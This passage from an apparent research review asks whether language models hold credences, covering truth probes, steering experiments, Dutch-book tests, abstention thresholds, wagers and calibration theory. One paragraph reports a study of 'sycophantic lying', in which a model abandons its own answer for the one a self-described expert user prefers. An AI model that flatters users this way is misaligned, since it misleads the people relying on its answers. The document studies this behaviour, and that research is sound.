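| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negations, with almost none in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negations, with negations on the other subject in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that completely ignored "not" would have classified about 18% of the negated science facts correctly. The probes did better than that but worse than chance. Training them on other negations and on the original versions of the test statements raised their accuracy to only slightly above chance.

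Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation is that many properties coincide with truth in the training data. A program that learns to recognise cows from pictures of cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow on sand. Similarly, a probe may detect that a statement is "true and contains no negation", or that people commonly believe it. More varied training data can rule out some of these properties. But the experimenter can only use statements she can label confidently, and textbooks and encyclopedias also accept most of those. A truth probe would be most useful on disputed questions, such as one in economics. There, truth and common opinion may differ, and she has no labels to show which of them the probe detects.

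Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether in 2022. Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the probe a statement and its negation, with readings $c^+$ and $c^-$, and minimises

$$(1 - c^+ - c^-)^2 + \min(c^+, c^-)^2$$

The first term makes the readings sum to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for every statement. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the second term also prevents the readings from being credences. The penalty is 0.16 for readings of 0.6 and 0.4 but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model is. When they tried the method on LLaMA 30B, the probes were between 50% and 57% accurate. At one layer, the average reading was 0.99 for statements without a negation and 0.01 for statements with one, so the readings were almost perfectly coherent but had nothing to do with truth.

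### Transfer to new topics

Later work has found better transfer in some cases. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that in more capable models, probes trained only on simple statements also work on logical transformations of them and on short answers to questions. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on bare sums detected errors with about 85% accuracy when similar sums appeared within written reasoning.

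Probes transfer less well between more distant tasks. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven sets of questions and tested each on the others. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to biology or mathematics. In plots of the hidden states, most of the sets formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was less visible than the difference between tasks. Training on the other six sets together didn't solve the problem. A wider mixture may help. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which training on more than 40 sets improved transfer.

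In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that a model contains some patterns that mark truth in a single area and others that mark it in many. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, and a probe trained on every kind of data in the study worked on all of it. Azizian and colleagues withheld the target task from training, so the failures they found are compatible with this result. A general pattern may exist even if finding it requires examples from each area.

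The probes of Ying and colleagues failed on what they call sycophantic lying. The model first answered a science or mathematics question, then received it again from a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and preferred a certain answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 at separating the cases where the model switched to the user's answer from those where it kept its own. Ying and colleagues treat the first answer as what the model believes and the switch as a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, and the model may have reasonably changed its mind. If it did, each answer expressed what it believed at the time, and a probe that read belief correctly should not have separated the two kinds of case.

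A model's judgement of its own answer is usually right, so a probe trained to detect correct answers may instead detect answers that the model endorses. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two by using correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu asked four models of up to 14 billion parameters questions about mathematics and film actors. After each answer, Lu asked "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" and kept only the cases where "Yes" had a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The probes used hidden states from the end of the answer, before the model received this follow-up question.

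A probe that tracked correctness would rank the right answers that the model rejected above the wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu trained probes on correctness in one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank the wrong but endorsed answers higher, with scores from 0.57 to 0.87. When he separated the pattern associated with correctness from the one associated with the model's judgement, only the judgement pattern transferred reliably.

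This result counts against using probes to detect lies or errors, but it gives some support to the idea that probes read credences, because a credence should follow the model's view of an answer even when that view is wrong. It also fits the finding by Kossen and colleagues that entropy probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on accuracy, since in both cases the property that carried over was a fact about the model rather than the world.

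However, Lu compared the hidden states with the model's own "Yes" or "No", so he showed that two confidence signals agree, not that either is a credence. As he notes, the shared signal might reflect how familiar or fluent an answer is, or a commitment to what the model has already said. He also selected questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and kept only its more confident judgements, so the results may not hold for ordinary answers.

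### Whether another model's hidden states do as well

A probe that reads a model's own confidence should need that model's hidden states, while a probe that works by detecting hard questions should do equally well with another model's. The results for the fine-tuned predictors in the last section don't show which explanation is right, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes predicted one model's errors from its own hidden states or from another model's, using only the states produced as the models processed the question. Over all the questions, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so the researchers also tested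 only the questions where one was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own states predicted its errors better in every comparison for factual questions, but had no advantage in mathematics.

The advantage on factual questions was small. In a version of the test with a fourth, larger model, the average gain on one set of trivia questions was between 0.015 and 0.034 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The gain appeared in the middle layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it depends on whether the model retrieves a particular fact from memory. The gain rules out a probe that works only by recognising questions that everyone finds hard, but the extra information may still not be a credence. Ashuach and colleagues also found that the names and nouns in a factual question, without its grammar, were enough for much of the prediction. A model might recognise the name of a film,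 and so be likely to know who directed it, without yet favouring any director.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the text a model writes before it reaches an answer. A probe on the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of output predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with a score of 0.76. A simple classifier based on the words alone scored 0.64, but a language model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the same text did about as well as the probe. Some signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question, which is more useful evidence because the question's topic and difficulty are the same for both.

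### Four conditions on a number

A probe's reading must do more than predict accuracy to count as belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and each is more demanding for a credence than for a yes-or-no belief.

For a yes-or-no belief, accuracy requires only that the probe classify most statements correctly, on subjects where the model should know the answers. A probe that gave 0.51 to every truth and 0.49 to every falsehood would pass. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy by a proper scoring rule, and this probe would score badly, with a Brier penalty of 0.24 per statement instead of one near zero. We should also test readings between the extremes. Their earlier paper suggests describing a random draw from an urn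 with six yellow balls and four purple ones. If the probe measures credence, its reading for "The ball drawn is purple" should be close to 0.4. The experimenter knows which credence is reasonable in this test, while ordinary labels record only whether a statement is true.

The accuracy condition applies only where the model ought to be well informed, because an experimenter who required accuracy everywhere would rule out false beliefs and end up measuring truth rather than belief.

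Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with one another, including for different wordings of the same claim. Readings of 0.9 for a claim and 0.4 for its denial are consistent as yes-or-no beliefs, since the probe accepts the claim and rejects the denial, but they are incoherent as credences because they sum to 1.3 instead of 1. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the probe to work on combinations of claims. If it gives 0.7 for "Paris is in France", it shouldn't give 0.8 for "Paris is in France and Proust was French".

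Uniformity means that the same method of reading the hidden states works across subjects. A given reading, such as 0.7, must also reflect the same degree of confidence about films as about arithmetic. Most of the transfer results above can't show this because they use ranking scores, which depend only on the order of the readings within a test set. A probe whose readings ran from 0.8 to 0.9 for films and from 0.1 to 0.2 for arithmetic could have a perfect ranking score on each subject and still give very different numbers for equal confidence.

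Failing the uniformity condition is weaker evidence against credences than failing the others. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as partly pragmatic, since a belief that researchers can't locate is of little use to them. A model could store its confidence about films differently from its confidence about sums and use both properly. It would then have credences, even though no single probe would read them all.

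The use criterion requires the model to rely on the state as it would rely on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If an experimenter changes the state representing "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should recommend something else, such as a newspaper. If the state is a credence, smaller changes should matter too. As the experimenter lowers the reading from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.5, the model should become more inclined to hedge or suggest a second form of protection, even before its first choice changes.

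### What changing the hidden state can show

Researchers can test whether a model uses the part of a hidden state that a probe reads by changing that part, as in the earlier experiment on singular and plural subjects. If the model's answers change in the expected direction, it probably uses something in that part. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) both report that altering confidence-related states changes how often a model declines to answer.

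A probe can detect truth well and still fail this test. Ying and colleagues found that pushing the hidden state along a pattern specific to one area made correct answers more probable relative to incorrect ones. The most general pattern best satisfied uniformity but did worst on use, since pushing the hidden state along it slightly worsened performance. This isn't conclusive, because the model might use the general information at another layer or token, but it is a good reason not to assume that a probe that works in every area has found the state that guides the model's answers.

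A successful intervention also leaves open what the state represents. A model could decide whether to hedge using a signal that a question is easy or a name is familiar. To test whether the state is such a signal or a credence, an experimenter could strengthen it while the model considers a claim it rejects. Suppose the model answers that Keller directed a film, and the claim is "Moreau directed it". If the state is a credence in that claim, strengthening it should move the model towards accepting the claim and make it less likely to name Keller or include the film in a list of his work. If the state represents ease or familiarity, the model should reject the claim more firmly, because it will be more confident in the answer it already favours.

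The state could also represent how much the user will approve of an answer. This is harder to separate from credence in the experiment by Ying and colleagues, because a user with a doctorate in mathematics supplies evidence as well as a preference. The experimenter could instead have the user say that she hopes Moreau directed the film but has no idea who did. Her hope is not evidence about the director, so it should not change a credence in Moreau. If the state rises anyway, and raising it artificially also makes the model more likely to name Moreau, then the model is using the state, but the state is probably a prediction of her approval.

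## Bets and choices as tests of credence

In Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example, a state counts as a belief partly because of the choices it produces. Choices can also be evidence of credence when an experimenter cannot look inside the network.

### Fair prices and Dutch books

Under Ramsey and de Finetti's method, someone has credence 0.8 that Keller directed a certain film if she is equally willing to buy or sell, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if he did. She must be willing to do both, because a buyer hoping for a bargain will offer less than she thinks the ticket is worth.

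Suppose she also prices a ticket on "Keller didn't direct it" at 40 cents. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so she gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whoever directed the film. If her prices had added up to 90 cents, he would have bought both tickets from her and made 10 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that, for a finite set of claims, a person's prices rule out a Dutch book if and only if they satisfy the probability axioms.

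Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this theorem to 15 models. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns, asked how likely the next day's return was to fall within various ranges, and treated the answers as prices. Let $p_i$ be the price of a $1 ticket on claim $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if the claim is true in outcome $j$ and 0 if it is false. A trader buys $b_i$ tickets on each claim, with a negative number meaning that he sells them. The most he can be sure of making per ticket is

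$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

In one case, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and one or the other 0.8167. If each ticket paid $1, a trader could buy tickets on the fall and the rise for about 78 cents in total and sell a ticket on either for about 82, making 3.3 cents whatever happened, or 1.1 cents per ticket. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per ticket for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The prices of 0.8 and 0.4 for Keller would yield 10 cents per ticket.

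The models never placed a bet, and each of these probabilities came from a separate conversation. A Dutch book against one person requires her to accept all the prices at the same time. If each conversation has its own agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, the trader profits from disagreement between agents, as he could from two bookmakers offering different odds.

### What else affects a price

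Even a person's betting prices depend on more than her credences. An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has many. Suppose a woman has $100, values wealth by its logarithm, and has a credence of 0.85 in a claim. She will pay at most about $74 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, because losing would leave her with only $26. An experimenter who ignored this effect of wealth would put her credence at 0.74. She would pay almost 85 cents for a ticket that pays $1, so small stakes remove most of the distortion, but they also give her less reason to think carefully.

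Some people also dislike risk itself and would refuse a fair bet even if every dollar mattered equally to them. Letting a person choose between the bet and a draw from an urn with the same prize, as in the earlier example, helps with both problems, because the two options then differ only in how likely she thinks she is to win. It doesn't help with someone who refuses to gamble at all, like Williamson's religious believer.

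### When to answer and when to abstain

A language model can face a kind of bet without any mention of money. Kalai and colleagues propose tests that set a confidence threshold and derive the penalty for a wrong answer from it. An experimenter can also set the penalty and derive the threshold. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer when its credence in its best answer is above $k/(1+k)$.

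| Penalty for a wrong answer, $k$ | Answer if credence is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 |

She can then measure credence by varying the penalty. If a model answers when $k$ is 3 and abstains when $k$ is 9, its credence is between 0.75 and 0.9, provided it maximizes its expected score.

### Does confidence drive the choice to abstain?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines the choice between answering and abstaining in four phases, using four models and 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. In the first phase, the models had to pick an answer. The researchers used other questions to rescale the probability of the chosen answer so that it matched accuracy as closely as possible. In a separate run, they asked the models for a confidence label. Neither measurement could be a by-product of a decision to abstain,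 because the models didn't yet have that option.

In the second phase, the models could reply "5" to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, compared with 64% when it had to answer them all. Its rescaled confidence from the first phase was the best predictor of whether it would abstain, with a standardised effect about ten times as large as those of the question's difficulty, its content or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, but confidence left much of the variation in GPT-4o's choices unexplained.

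The researchers also estimated the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Under the rule above, a model that switches from abstaining to answering at confidence $c$ acts as though the penalty for a wrong answer were $c/(1-c)$.

| Model | Abstained | Confidence at the switch | Implied penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 0.74 | 2.9 |
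| Qwen 80B | 44% | 0.68 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 0.38 | 0.6 |

These penalties are correct only if the rescaled probability is the model's credence. If Gemma's credence at the switch was really 0.6, its implied penalty would be 1.5. A model that rarely abstains may be very confident or may give little weight to errors, and an experimenter can't tell which from its choices without knowing the penalty it attaches to an error. The prompt set no points, so that penalty is unknown here.

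The third phase tested whether changing the model's internal states would change its choices. The researchers compared Gemma's hidden states at the end of the prompt in cases where its best answer was much more probable than abstaining and cases where the two probabilities were close. They then shifted the hidden states along the difference between these two sets while Gemma considered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without any shift, 66.5% under the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7% under the strongest shift towards high confidence.

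The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the listed answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned a given level of confidence into a choice. The 67% figure is of limited use because "confidence in abstaining" is the probability of the reply "5", and the model always gave its most probable reply, so a large enough shift away from "5" necessarily changes the choice. The push may have changed the model's general willingness to answer rather than its credence in any particular answer. A direction found in the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain, would be better evidence.

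In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models had to judge their confidence without writing it down. All four abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when their confidence in the first phase had been lower. For GPT-4o, the standardised effects were 1.03 for the threshold and 1.09 for confidence. But GPT-4o didn't apply the thresholds literally. When its rescaled confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. The instruction had little effect on Gemma until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the most effective one.

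Stated confidence helped predict abstention in every model, even after the researchers controlled for the rescaled probability. Yet it was worse than the rescaled probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with scores of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. This fits the idea that a model's choices follow its own assessment of an answer, even when that assessment is wrong. But Gemma's hidden states from the first phase contained further information about when it would abstain, so neither the output probability nor the stated confidence fully captures what guides the choice.

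### Wagers

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models bet a fictional currency on whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. Each bettor started with a million coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, and those with stakes of 40,000 or more were right 99% of the time (168 of 170). Overall accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

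The stakes rank the predictions by confidence but don't provide credences, because at even odds a bet is worthwhile at any credence above 0.5. Each round had 150 predictions, and the total stake couldn't exceed the bettor's balance. To maximise its expected balance in the first round, a bettor should have put one coin on most predictions and nearly all its money on the ten or so it was surest of. The models spread their money much more widely. They also saw the results after each round, and both their balances and their accuracy grew, so stakes and accuracy may be linked partly because later bets were larger and better informed. To measure a credence, Todasco would have had to vary the odds on a single prediction and find the odds at which the model switched sides.

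### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

If a model says that an event is 60% likely and then refuses a bet that pays 2 to 1 on it, one of the two responses seems not to express its credence. In 2025, Pal and colleagues tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, and other researchers cite their work as evidence that models' bets and stated beliefs are inconsistent. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) uses the term "action-belief gap" for findings of this kind, which cover bets in prediction markets, decisions to use a tool and replies to users who challenge an answer.

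Nobody knows what a model values, so a more exact comparison can't assume particular values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use two tests that avoid doing so. The first checks whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and, in separate conversations, recommends treating 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 have the disease, compared with 10 of the other 50, the model's decisions partly separated the ill from the healthy, even though it had given every patient the same probability. The second test checks whether a higher stated probability moves the model towards actions that are better if the patient is ill.

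On diagnostic tasks in four areas of medicine, Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, though not much in the strongest models. The models could still have used the same credence for speaking and acting. If a model's stated probability varies at random around its credence, a decision based on that credence will contain some information that the stated probability has lost.

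Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for such noise by treating every response as an imperfect sign of one underlying number, $z$. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game with secret roles, and predicting the results of survey experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, three about probability and 13 about what to do. Many of the decisions came in matched sets of three:

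- act if the probability of the event is above 20%
- act, given that missing the event costs four times as much as a false alarm
- take a bet that wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't

The bet is fair at a credence of 1/(4+1), or 0.2, so all three wordings call for the same decision. To connect $z$ to each decision, Smolin and Wilder fit

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

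with $\beta$ above 0, so that a higher $z$ always makes acting more likely. The fitted threshold is the value of $z$ at which the model acts half the time.

For the most capable models, a value of $z$ inferred from the probability questions predicted the decisions well, and a value inferred from the decisions also predicted the probability answers well. The predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. They stayed accurate for a wording or an area that Smolin and Wilder left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable and often acted only at a higher $z$ when the choice was worded as a bet. Risk aversion could explain the higher threshold, so it doesn't show that these models lack credences. The difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted.

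In the same study, two of the models wrote several independent pieces of reasoning about the same case, then stated a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Comparisons across conversations therefore need care, because a model that states a probability in one conversation and bets in another may have reasoned its way to a different credence in each. An experimenter can reduce this problem by asking for the probability and the bet in separate continuations of the same reasoning.

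### Missing stakes and other explanations

People who bet their own money have a reason to choose well. A model has no evident use for points or coins, and Yamin and colleagues note that it is hard to offer a model a credible incentive. Even if its choices shift correctly with the odds, this may show only that it can work out what someone who wanted the points would do.

One way round this is to use stakes already present in a task. Suppose a model is compiling a list of Keller's films and may look up only three facts. Lookups are most useful for the films it is least sure about, since it is most likely to list or omit those by mistake. If the model uses its lookups on the films whose tickets it had priced closest to 50 cents, the prices have predicted a choice that involves no coins. The experimenter still has to assume that the model is trying to make the list accurate, but she can check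 this by watching how it handles the rest of the task.

A model may also be playing the part of a bettor, since its training text contains many of them. The experimenter could test this by keeping the evidence the same and changing the person placing the bets. A reckless gambler should pay more than a cautious one for every risky ticket, but if both use the model's own credences, they should rank the tickets in the same order. She could then describe a fan who is convinced that Moreau directed the film. If the model bets on Moreau, it can base bets on beliefs it has only been given to act out. She would then need to compare its ordinary bets with its behaviour when no bettor is involved, for example by checking whether it corrects a user who credits Moreau. If it favours Keller only when betting, it is probably playing a role when it bets.

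The model might instead calculate its bet from the confidence it would state. It could arrive at "85%" as it does when asked how sure it is, then work out that 80 cents is a good price. Agreement between the bet and the stated confidence would then be no more informative than asking for the confidence twice. Using separate conversations and allowing only a one-word reply stops the model from copying a number it has already written, but it could still do the calculation internally. This explanation fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that the strongest models come closest to behaving as if they first estimate a probability and then apply the stated rule.

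A sharper test could use further training to lower the model's stated confidence by 20 points, without training it on any choices. If its bets stayed the same, the model couldn't be calculating them from the confidence it states. If its bets shifted to match the lower confidence, the result would be unclear, because the training might have lowered the credence itself.

Interpretationists wouldn't need to exclude the calculation, because they hold that if one number predicts a model's choices across many situations, that number is its credence, however the model makes those choices. They could still object that one-off decisions in three areas are a small sample of behaviour.

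Mentalists, who think that credences are internal states, would want to know what produces the pattern. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. To persuade a mentalist, an experimenter would have to change one internal state and find that different choices shift by matching amounts. If the change lowers the price a model will pay for a ticket on Keller from 85 cents to 70, the model should also stop answering "Keller" when a wrong answer loses three points, but keep answering "Keller" when it loses one.

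## What calibration and coherence show

Bets and choices test what a model does with its confidence. Researchers more often test whether the confidence is accurate. A calibrated signal can look like strong evidence of credences, by the following argument:

1. A model's confidence signal is calibrated. Of the answers to which it gives 0.7, for example, 70% are right.
2. The best explanation is that the model assesses how likely each answer is to be right.
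3. Such an assessment is a degree of belief in the answer.

The signal would then measure the model's credences. Experiments have established the first premise for some signals, but the other two premises have counterexamples.

### Calibration without credences

Suppose a model gets 62% of a set of questions right, and a program attaches the number 0.62 to every answer. As Matta and colleagues point out, this constant signal is perfectly calibrated. All the answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.62. But the program has assessed nothing, so the second premise fails. LLaMA-3.2-3B, one of the models they tested, came close to this. It got every question wrong, and its results imply that it stated a confidence of 0 after every answer, so its calibration error was 0.

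Dividing the questions into groups can show that a constant signal is miscalibrated even if it matches the model's overall accuracy. If half the questions are about cities, and the model gets 90% of those right but only 34% of the rest, a constant signal of 0.62 is off by 0.28 in both groups. Matta and colleagues also consider the group of questions that the model answered wrongly, where any signal above 0 is miscalibrated. That test is too strict, because someone with credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads would look overconfident if we counted only the tosses that came up tails. A fair test divides the questions by something the experimenter knows before marking the answers, such as their topic.

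An actuarial table can pass the fairer test. It might give people aged 60 a 1% chance of dying within a year and people aged 80 a 6% chance, and be right about both groups. The table contains a good estimate for each person but has no beliefs, so the third premise is false as it stands. The actuary who relies on the table to price a policy has the credence. Unlike a table, a language model also produces answers, and it may use its estimates to produce them. That is a good reason to take credences in models more seriously than credences in tables, but calibration doesn't show whether a model uses its estimates this way.

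Imitation is harder to rule out. Suppose a network learns to predict what chance of rain a calibrated weather forecaster will announce, using the same pressure charts she uses. On new days its figures are as accurate as hers, so it must be responding to the features of the charts that make rain likely rather than repeating her old forecasts. But it is still predicting her announcement, not the rain. If she habitually added ten points before public holidays, the network would add them too, whereas one trained to predict rain would not. The equivalent test for a language model uses questions on which people are confidently wrong.

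Miscalibration doesn't show that a model lacks credences, either. A driver who is 90% sure of each turn but gets 30% of them wrong is overconfident, so she must have some degree of confidence. Careful people can be miscalibrated too, for instance if they learned their facts from an unreliable almanac. So when a post-trained model's probabilities stop matching its accuracy, the model may have poor credences, or it may have good ones that those probabilities no longer express.

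### How training on tokens produces calibration about meanings

Base models are often calibrated about the meaning of their answers, although their training only scores individual tokens. To explain this, Nakkiran and colleagues sort replies into classes by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The model's semantic confidence is the total probability of its most likely class. The model is semantically calibrated if that class is right in 70% of the cases where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level.

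In the earlier example of overconfidence, a base model gave its top answers a probability of 70%, but only 60% of them were right. It could correct this by multiplying the probability of every reply in its top class by the same factor, $e^{\tau}$, and rescaling so that the total is 1. A factor of 0.64 turns 0.7 into 0.6. Since this leaves the proportions within the top class and among the other replies unchanged, it affects the log loss only through the total for the top class. That part of the loss averages

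$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

before the change and 0.673 after it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind, at any level of confidence, would lower its average loss.

They then conjecture that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. A language model can adjust a reply only one token at a time, so it has to know how each token changes the chance of ending up in the top class. If $g$ is that chance after a given token, the token's probability must be multiplied by

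$$1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g$$

before rescaling. For the capital of France, the factor is 0.64 for "Paris", where $g$ is about 1, and 1 for "Rome", where $g$ is about 0. For "It's", which could introduce any city, $g$ is 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. To make the adjustment, then, the network must have some idea of how likely it is to name Paris before it has chosen its words.

This leads to a test that needs no answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a mathematics question alone. Where the add-on learned this easily, the model tended to be well calibrated. This fits their finding that base models were about equally well calibrated whether they were large or small and whether they answered in a word or a sentence. It also explains why step-by-step reasoning can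 disturb calibration, since a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

Only the link between calibration and loss has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues support the other steps with proofs of weaker claims and with experimental results.

### Does the explanation need credences?

The explanation requires the network to predict its own answer, which training compares with a text, but not to estimate what is true. The theorem also holds for any way of sorting replies. If a base model could easily predict how likely its answer was to begin with a vowel, it should also be calibrated about that, but nobody would take this as a sign that it had beliefs about France.

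Calibration about meanings is therefore calibration about the truth only where the training text is mostly right. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory doesn't predict calibration on TruthfulQA, Stephanie Lin and colleagues' set of questions about popular misconceptions. A model that only imitated its training text would also be miscalibrated there.

Image classifiers provide another reason to doubt that calibration requires credences. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers of language models stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often continue past that point because accuracy is still improving, and some of the resulting networks are severely overconfident. A classifier could be calibrated at one stage of training and overconfident at a later one, and it would be strange to conclude that it had credences at first and then lost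 them.

If the explanation is right, a calibrated base model can work out, before it answers, a quantity that varies from question to question and matches how often it will be right. That quantity might be a credence in the answer, but only if the model also uses it for something besides choosing the next token, such as deciding whether to check the answer.

### The accuracy argument for coherence

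Coherence is a further test, and the constant signal fails it. If it assigns 0.62 to each of three rival directors of the same film, the probabilities add up to 1.86, when they should total no more than 1. The Dutch book argument for coherence is that someone with incoherent credences can be led to accept a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. In 1998 James Joyce gave another argument, which depends only on accuracy.

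Suppose someone has credence 0.8 that Keller directed a film and 0.4 that he didn't. The table shows the total Brier penalty for her two credences, so lower scores are better.

| Credences in the claim and its denial | Score if Keller directed it | Score if he didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

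The second pair is closer to the truth whoever directed the film, so she can tell that her credences are defective without learning anything about Keller. In general, if two such credences add up to $1+s$, lowering each by $s/2$ improves the score by $s^2/2$ in both cases. Here $s$ is 0.2 and the improvement is 0.02. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in all possible cases. Coherent credences can't be improved on in this way. For instance, moving from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2 improves the score to 0.08 if Keller directed the film but worsens it to 1.28 if he didn't.

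Coherent credences can still be very inaccurate. If Keller did direct the film, a credence of 0.1 that Keller directed it and 0.9 that Keller didn't scores 1.62, far worse than the 0.20 for the incoherent pair 0.8 and 0.4. The argument shows that an incoherent believer could do better, but it doesn't show that she is badly informed.

### Which models should be coherent

Joyce's argument applies only to a system that aims at the truth, so Hofweber and colleagues apply it to models trained to be truthful, not to base models. Unlike the world people learn from, the text a base model learns from contains many contradictions. If "Does this diet work?" is usually followed by "yes" in that text, and so is "Does this diet fail?", a good predictor of text will give "yes" a probability above 0.5 after both questions, and making its answers coherent would make its predictions worse.

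Hofweber and colleagues compare such a model to a toaster, which can't be irrational because standards of rationality don't apply to it. The comparison needs qualifying, because the softmax function does make a base model's next-token probabilities sum to 1 after any one input. The incoherence arises between answers to two different questions, which softmax doesn't connect.

A model trained for truthfulness is subject to both standards, because it was first trained on inconsistent text. When it contradicts itself, Hofweber and colleagues see no easy way to tell whether it has failed to be rational or has accurately modelled its training data. They suggest training new models on artificial text whose consistency the experimenter controls.

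### Incoherent judgments about future events

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked for the probability of each event and of various combinations, then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero. For example,

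$$P(\text{rainy}) + P(\text{cold but not rainy}) - P(\text{rainy or cold}) = 0$$

All four models deviated from zero in the same pattern as people. The total was generally too high when more terms were added than subtracted. The larger model in each family came closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory of human judgment that assumes coherent probabilities underneath. The judge draws $N$ mental samples of an event whose underlying probability is $\theta$, then combines them with a prior of strength $\beta$ that pulls the result towards 0.5. The average report is

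$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With eight samples and $\beta = 1$, the average report for an underlying probability $\theta$ is $0.8\theta + 0.1$. Underlying probabilities of 0.5 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain and 0.7 for either are coherent, since 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0. The corresponding average reports are 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, for which the same calculation gives 0.10.

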